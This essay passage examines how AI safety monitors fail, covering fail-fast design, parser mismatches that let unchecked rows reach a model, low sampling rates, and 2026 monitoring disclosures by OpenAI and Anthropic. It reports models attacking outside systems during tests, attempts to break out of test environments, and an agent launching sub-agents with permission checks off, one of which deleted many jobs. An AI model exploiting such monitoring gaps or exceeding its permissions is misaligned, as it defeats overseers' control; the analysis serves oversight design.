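The opposite approach is to fail fast, which means stopping with a clear error as soon as something is wrong. *Need Robust Software?*, an essay for programmers, gives the example of a function that returns the size of a file. If the file doesn't exist, a strict version raises an error, while a forgiving version returns zero, the same result as for an empty file. According to the essay, strict programs crash often at first, but their developers fix each fault quickly and the programs become very stable. The essay offers no measurements to support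 this, though its reasoning about hidden faults is sound.

A part can fail fast as long as the system around it expects the failure and has a plan for it. In the November outage, `unwrap` failed fast and stopped traffic, while the old proxy kept running and gave millions of wrong scores. The detector could have rejected the file at once and sent an alert while the proxy around it kept using the old file. Cloudflare has since banned `unwrap` outside tests and a build file, and uses AI code reviews to enforce such rules.

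How strict a monitor should be also depends on where the input comes from. The operator writes the configuration files and can correct them, so there is little reason to accept a faulty one. Users often send messages with stray characters and broken tables, and a monitor that refused them all would be useless. It should repair small errors, but the monitored model has to read the same repaired text. Suppose a damaged spreadsheet has 5,000 rows, and the monitor's error-tolerant parser stops after 200 without reporting an error. If the monitor approves the file and the model's parser recovers all 5,000 rows, the model will read 4,800 rows that the monitor never checked.

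### What AI developers disclosed in 2026

In August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts of gaps in their monitoring after models attacked outside computer systems during security tests. Most were gaps in coverage, where the classifiers weren't running or were running on only a sample.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company had focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, such as internal use of its best models, and hadn't monitored every run in which a model used tools. Its new system is a cascade in which activation classifiers run on every token the model writes and pass suspicious activity to automated investigators that use more computing power. OpenAI estimates that the system adds roughly 20% to the computation it monitors, though this varies a lot.

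OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after the system detects suspicious activity. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, so the rule makes people fail closed. However, the two periods add up to an hour, during which an agent can do a great deal. The 30-minute alert is also a target, and OpenAI gives no figures for how often it meets it.

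At Anthropic, the share of traffic that monitors read varied widely. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's summary of the company's report, lists the rates for monitors that review internal traffic afterwards:

| Internal traffic | Share that a monitor reads |
|---|---|
| Reasoning output from common agent software | All |
| Other reasoning output with signs of tool use | 5% |
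| Important tool calls by common coding agents | 25% |
| Other requests with signs of tool use | 0.2% |
| Everything else | 0.02%, not consistently |

The monitor reads only what the model wrote in the first two rows, and also reads the prompt in the others. A second stage removes false alarms and leaves about 50 cases a week for people to read.

If 0.2% of runs reach the monitor, a harmful behaviour that occurs in only one run has a 1 in 500 chance of reaching it. If the behaviour occurs in 100 separate runs, the monitor has an 18% chance of reading at least one, and it takes about 350 runs for that chance to reach 50%. According to ai.rud.is, the incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of the risk all took place in traffic monitored at the 0.2% rate.

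A letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, cites Anthropic's account that the earliest incident it disclosed happened in April and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The letter points out that nothing in Anthropic's reply suggests its own systems would have found the incidents.

Anthropic acknowledges that it had mostly monitored evaluations by reviewing a sample of records afterwards. It has now added a real-time classifier. If a model tries to break out of a test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

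The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes another failure at Anthropic, which lasted eleven months. The company pays outside workers to talk to its models and rate the answers. From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting meant for internal use switched off the classifiers that block help with biological weapons for all of this traffic, about 133 million exchanges. It also switched off the log of flagged messages, so there was no record of what the classifiers would have blocked.

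Comparing the number of flags with the number expected could have exposed this problem early. If the classifiers normally flagged one exchange in 10,000, that traffic would have produced about 13,300 flags. Sending a test message with a known verdict could have revealed the problem on the first day. Both checks have to run outside the monitor, because a setting that disables the monitor may also disable its reports.

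Because Anthropic had kept the conversations, it could examine them later. A language model, Claude Sonnet 5, read all the human messages and flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate safety tests. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clear misuse. This is reassuring, but Sonnet may have missed some harmful conversations. Checking a random sample of the conversations it didn't flag would help show how many, but The Next Web mentions no such check.

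In another case, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. Old instructions led it to start other agents with permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of computing jobs. No monitor covered the agents, so people noticed only because the jobs had disappeared. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but ai.rud.is reports that the company has no monitoring record to confirm this.

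These disclosures come from two companies that chose to publish them, so they don't show whether other developers have better or worse coverage.

### What the law requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act is the most direct rule on robustness. It requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure to an appropriate level throughout their use, and as resilient as possible to errors and faults. It mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this, but sets no required availability or miss rate and doesn't specify whether systems should fail open or closed.

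The duty doesn't apply yet. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as recruitment and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as machinery.

Whether Article 15 applies to a monitor depends on what the monitor is for. A filter on a general chatbot isn't normally a high-risk system in its own right. If a company builds the same filter into software that selects job applicants, the whole system, including the filter, has to meet the requirements. A monitor can also be high-risk itself if it is a safety component of certain products or of critical infrastructure.

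General-purpose models have separate rules. The EU's code of practice for them, published in July 2025, is voluntary, and developers can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety chapter covers only the most capable models, those with "systemic risk". Developers who follow the chapter have to assess serious risks from these models and reduce them to an acceptable level. The chapter lists monitoring and filtering a model's inputs and outputs as one way to reduce risk, so a developer who relies on a monitor for this needs evidence that it works.

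OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the company's duties under the AI Act and a California law on frontier models, follows the same pattern. Its processes apply to models that OpenAI has released and, in some cases, to models it uses internally, where the concern is that they might evade oversight. None of these rules resembles tool qualification in aviation, which requires evidence about the checking software itself.
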